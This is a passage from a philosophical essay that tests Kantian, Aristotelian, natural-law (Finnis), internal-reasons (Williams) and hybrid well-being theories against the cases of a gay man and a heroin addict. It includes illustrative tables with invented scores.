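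The test is harder to apply to the gay man, because the result depends on how one describes his maxim. If he resolves to have sex only with men, he cannot will that every man do the same without willing the end of the human race. But a rule of lifelong celibacy would also end the human race, and Kant himself never married or had children. If the gay man instead resolves to share his life with a willing adult whom he loves, everyone could do the same. Kant gave no clear rule for choosing between such descriptions. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he condemned sex between men as unnatural, a judgment that rests on a belief about the purpose of sex rather than on the test. In the same book, he condemned stupefying oneself with opium and warned that the drug leaves people dejected and in need of a larger dose.

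Kant would therefore have told both the addict and the gay man to resist their desires. A Kantian who rejects Kant's belief about sex can say this only to the addict. Neither Kant nor this Kantian has to tell the gay man to stop feeling attracted to men. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant wrote that natural inclinations are good in themselves, and that trying to root them out would be futile and blameworthy.

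In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks the temperate person, whose appetites agree with reason, above the self-controlled person, who has bad appetites but resists them. Below both is the person who knows better but gives in, like a heroin addict who resolves every morning to stop and relapses every evening. Aristotle thought that character comes from practice, so on his view the addict should first learn to resist heroin, and then hope to stop being tempted by it.

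Many people would reverse Aristotle's ranking, because someone who resists a craving for heroin seems to deserve more credit than someone who has never wanted it. Philippa Foot offered a compromise in *Virtues and Vices* (1978). Roughly, she held that difficulty adds to a person's credit when it comes from his circumstances, as when a poor man resists a chance to steal, but not when it comes from a fault in his character. If the drug produced the addict's craving, he may deserve great credit for resisting it and still have good reason to want it gone.

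Aristotle would probably have told the gay man to reshape his desire too. In *The Good of Marriage and the Morality of Sexual Relations*, the legal philosopher John Finnis (1998) points out that the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas compared sex between men with cannibalism and eating dirt, a comparison he took from Aristotle. But Aristotle's training can only bring a person's feelings into line with a judgment, which may be wrong. If love between men is good, the gay man should train himself out of his shame, perhaps by introducing his partner to one friend after another. That may be slow, but attempts to retrain the attraction have a much worse record.

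### Finnis on the good of marriage

Finnis has his own list, and it leads him to tell the gay man to resist. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he named seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He later counted marriage as a basic good too, citing Aquinas. By marriage he means a shared life with two inseparable purposes, the raising of children and the friendship of husband and wife. His argument against sex between men runs roughly as follows:

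1. A person's body is part of him and not a tool that he uses.
2. A man and a woman reproduce as a single biological unit, so intercourse of the reproductive kind can unite them as persons and let them experience their marriage.
3. Other sexual acts cannot do this. The partners may hope to express love, but they use their bodies as instruments and each gets only individual gratification.
4. Anyone who chooses such acts, or deliberately approves of them, acts against the good of marriage.

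Finnis approaches the fourth and most surprising step through a series of cases. In the first, a husband would have sex with an attractive stranger right now if she were available and his wife were not. Finnis thinks this man cannot fully give himself to his wife, even if he never meets the stranger. In the second, a wife is faithful today but willing to take a lover if her husband goes to war. In the third, a man will be faithful while he is married but, if he were single, would look for sex once a week to keep fit. In the last, someone wants nothing of the kind for himself but thinks it fine for unmarried people. Finnis argues that even this person is conditionally willing to do what they do, because he would do it in their place.

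Finnis holds that basic goods are good for anyone, so even a man who is exclusively and irreversibly attracted to men, and who will never marry, can act against marriage. On this view, marriage is a good for him whether or not he desires it.

Finnis also rejects contraception, masturbation and all sex outside marriage, so the argument does not single out gay men. As he reads Aquinas, conduct counts as natural because it is reasonable, so he does not infer what is right from what is natural. He also separates the wrongness of an act from the blame a person deserves for it, which passion or confusion may greatly reduce. He asks the man to resist acting on his desires, not to succeed in changing them. Catholic News Agency's *What the Church teaches about homosexual inclinations* similarly explains that this teaching rests on a doctrine about the choice to engage in homosexual acts.

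Some defenders of gay relationships argue that attraction to men must be good for a gay man because it is natural to him. Finnis convincingly answers with Aquinas's point that a pleasure can become natural to an individual through some defect, just as sweet food tastes bitter to someone with a fever. If a pleasure were good whenever it was natural to someone, the same argument would justify cannibalism, or heroin for an addict whose body has come to need it. But this answer doesn't show that the gay man's attraction is a defect, and Finnis needs a further argument, based on the good of marriage, to show that acting on it is wrong.

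### The infertile couple

Finnis allows a husband and wife to have sex when they know that they cannot conceive. Such couples have sex for pleasure and to express love or friendship, and committed gay couples have sex for the same reasons. In a 1995 exchange that Commonweal later described, the political theorist Stephen Macedo asked why these reasons were good enough for the husband and wife but not for the gay couple.

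Finnis replies that an infertile couple can do together everything any couple must do to consummate a marriage, and that their act is of the same kind as the acts that lead to conception. He adds that every married couple is infertile most of the time, because conception is possible on only four or five days in each cycle. Nobody thinks the nature of their intercourse changes on the other days.

Corvino (2005), in *Homosexuality and the PIB Argument*, finds this unconvincing. (The initials stand for polygamy, incest and bestiality, which some opponents of gay relationships say one must also accept.) Two of Finnis's allies, Patrick Lee and Robert George, offer an analogy about a man called Smith, who has a digestive disorder. They say that even if his stomach closed and he had to get his food through a drip, his eating would still be a "nourishing-type act". Corvino thinks this stretches the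 phrase until it has no moral significance, because Smith knows that the food cannot nourish him. Corvino also quotes the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman, who compared a sterile person's genitals to an unloaded gun. Pulling the trigger of a gun you know is unloaded is no closer to homicide than pointing a finger and saying "bang".

Finnis can fairly answer that an organ keeps its function when it is not working, just as a sleeping man's eyes are still eyes. But this only shows how to classify the act biologically, and Finnis himself says nobody can deduce value from biological facts. He still has to explain why the biological union matters to a couple who know they will never conceive, apart from the love and pleasure Macedo mentioned.

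Corvino's own case for gay relationships starts from his opponents' view that an infertile couple's relationship can be good. It may give the couple pleasure, communication, emotional growth, stability and long-term fulfilment. Gay couples appear to get the same things, so anyone who judges them differently has to say why. An opponent might reply that friendship and a shared home are good, but that the couple could have these without sex. Corvino answers that sex often builds and renews love, which is why people worry about sexless marriages. He doesn't need a complete list of goods, because the comparison works whichever of these things makes the infertile couple's relationship good.

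Corvino also attacks the third step of Finnis's argument. If gay partners wanted only gratification, they could get it more easily alone, but they often go to great trouble to be with one particular person. He grants that people might be systematically deceived about what they are doing, but says that Finnis needs evidence for such a large departure from common sense. This objection is hard to answer, because if Finnis dismisses every couple's account of their intimacy as an illusion, it is unclear what evidence could count against him.

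Finnis objects in turn that Koppelman gives no reason why a gay partnership should be permanent or limited to two people. Corvino replies that Finnis has a similar problem, since a man with two wives could have loving, committed intercourse with each of them that is open to children. Neither objection shows that the other side is wrong about the gay man and his partner.

The two sides can agree about friendship, knowledge and health and still reach opposite verdicts, because Finnis includes one more good:

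| | List with intimacy, but without Finnis's good of marriage | List with Finnis's good of marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Gay man who has sex with his partner | Gains a good | Acts against a good |
| Married couple who use contraception | Gain a good | Act against a good |
| Infertile married couple | Gain a good | Gain a good |
| Addict who uses heroin | Loses several goods | Loses several goods |

### More than a record of approval

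Each side can accuse the other of merely writing down what its own community honours. Finnis can point out that his list conflicts with the views of his society, where most people accept contraception. That shows he isn't copying current opinion, but he could still be recording the opinion of an older community, the Catholic Church. An argument's popularity doesn't determine whether it is right. A writer in the Claremont Review of Books makes this point about Aquinas, whose argument was widely accepted a century ago and is widely rejected today.

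Finnis thinks that people grasp basic goods by understanding them, without deducing them from anything else. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, he defends one of these goods, knowledge, with an argument that does not rely on approval. Anyone who seriously argues that knowledge is not worth having must think this conclusion is worth knowing, which undermines the claim. The argument may work for knowledge, but there is no comparable one for marriage, because a person can deny that marriage, as Finnis describes it, is a basic good without contradicting himself.

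Another approach is to separate general goods from the forms societies give them. Koppelman explains in *Critiquing Hadley Arkes’s not-so-mere Natural Law Theory* that Aquinas recognized two ways of deriving rules from natural law. Some rules follow as conclusions from its principles, while others are specific choices a community has to make, such as which side of the road to drive on. Perhaps intimacy belongs on any plausible list of goods, while rules about who may form a household are choices of the second kind. Finnis would deny this about marriage, but the distinction at least makes the disagreement more precise.

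Agnes Callard suspects that the major moral theories never escaped desire and approval. In *Open Socrates* (2025), she describes two "savage commands". The body's command drives people towards pleasure and away from pain, and the group's moves them through pride and shame. According to RealClearBooks' *A Question Well-Posed* (2025), she thinks these commands underlie the dominant schools of ethics. She sees utilitarianism as an attempt to tame the bodily command. Tallent, in *socrates and psychoanalysis*, quotes her account of how Kant tamed the group's command. He asked each person to see himself as a member of an ideal community of all rational beings, in place of loyalty to an actual group. Callard reads Aristotle as trying to harmonize the two commands.

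These theories may be correct even if Callard is right about where they came from. Kant's community includes the gay man, whose actual community would rather exclude him, so the taming makes a difference. Her more useful claim is that people who follow the commands waver. The gay man may follow his attraction on Friday and his shame on Sunday, and feel sure both times. Callard recommends following Socrates, who tested his answers in conversation with people prepared to refute them.

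In the dispute about marriage, criticism made Finnis's view clearer but did not change his verdict. Replying to Koppelman, he admitted that he had once incautiously described the union as one of organs, when he meant a union of the man and the woman. An addict who takes up Callard's suggestion also has to decide whether to buy heroin tonight, probably before the conversation reaches any conclusion.

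### Owen Wingrave

Even if a theorist could prove that a list of goods was correct, some of those goods might mean nothing to a particular person. Railton held that a person's good must be able to engage him. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated a related problem with Owen Wingrave, the hero of a ghost story by Henry James. Owen comes from a military family and is preparing for officer training at Sandhurst when he decides that war is barbaric. Mantex's *Owen Wingrave* recounts that Owen's grandfather and aunt threaten to disinherit him and believe he is making excuses for cowardice. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Williams supposes that Owen hates everything about military life and that none of his desires would lead him to join the army. His family still insists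 that he has a reason to join.

On Williams's view, the family is wrong. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives they already have. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires. Sound deliberation also corrects false beliefs, much as Railton's adviser does. Williams called reasons of this kind internal. An external reason would apply to Owen whatever his motives were, and Williams argued that there are no such reasons. He thought a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and he could not see how reasoning alone would move someone like Owen if the family's case appealed to none of his existing motives.

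If Owen's family threatens to disinherit him and he wants his inheritance, he now has an internal reason to join the army, but it isn't the one his relatives claimed he had all along. Similarly, the gay man's neighbours can give him a reason to marry a woman by threatening his job, without showing that the marriage has any value for him.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this view with Kant's, on which knowing that something is right gives a person a reason to do it, whatever he desires. Kantians can reply that every rational agent is capable of acting on such knowledge, so these reasons meet Williams's condition after all. The philosopher John McDowell replied differently in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), arguing that a change of outlook, such as a conversion, may let someone correctly see a reason he could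 not have reached by deliberating from his old motives. That is possible, but Owen's family would say that the army had helped him see correctly, and the gay man's pastor would say that the church had done the same for him.

Williams's view protects Owen, but it also seems to imply that some addicts have no reason to stop. Most addicts care about something that heroin threatens, so they have an internal reason to stop. One who no longer cares about his health, his daughter or anything else may have none. A list theorist can accept this and still hold that recovery would be good for him, because Williams's argument is about reasons, not well-being. His sister's concern for him could then give her a reason to help him recover, even if he has no reason to cooperate.

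### Worth and endorsement together

Guy Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) offers list theorists a partial answer to the charge of alienation. Fletcher chooses goods that involve a person's attitudes, such as friendship, achievement and happiness. Nobody can be someone's friend, for example, without caring about him. On such a list, the gay man's dutiful marriage doesn't give him the good of intimacy, because intimacy requires feelings he lacks. But this answer doesn't cover goods that a person can have without caring about them, such as health.

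Other theorists hold hybrid theories, on which something benefits a person only if it has worth and he also wants, enjoys or endorses it. Parfit considered a view of this kind, and Shelly Kagan explored another in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009). Ronald Dworkin held that a person's life goes better only through things he endorses. His *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990) discusses a case close to the gay man's, in which a man gives up relationships with men for fear of punishment. Dworkin argued that if the man never comes to endorse the life he leads instead, the threat has not improved his life, even if that life would otherwise be better.

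A simple hybrid theory multiplies a thing's worth by the person's engagement with it. The following scores out of 10 are invented, and they assume that love between men has as much worth as love between a man and a woman:

| | Worth | Engagement | Worth × engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay man with a man he loves | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| The same relationship, spoiled by shame | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Gay man married to a woman | 8 | 1 | 8 |
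| Addict using heroin | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Addict's time with his daughter | 9 | 7 | 63 |
| The same, after he has stopped caring | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows look right. Heroin does the addict no good, however much he craves it, and the relatives who assure the gay man that marriage is good for him leave out his lack of engagement. The theorist can also say how condemnation harms him, since shame reduces what he gets from a relationship without making it less worthwhile. (If heroin gives the addict pleasure, many theorists would score its worth a little above zero.)

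The last row is a problem because the theorist has to say that once the addict stops caring about his daughter, he loses nothing by missing time with her. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would give that time some value again, but it would also give heroin a score of 10 for the craving alone. A theorist could keep multiplication and compare the addict's life with the one he would have if he recovered his love for her. Recovery would then be very good for him, although he cannot see that now. But the pastor can make the same comparison with a life in which the gay man has come to love celibacy. To answer the pastor, the theorist has to defend the scores in the first column, and he cannot do that by appealing to what the men endorse.
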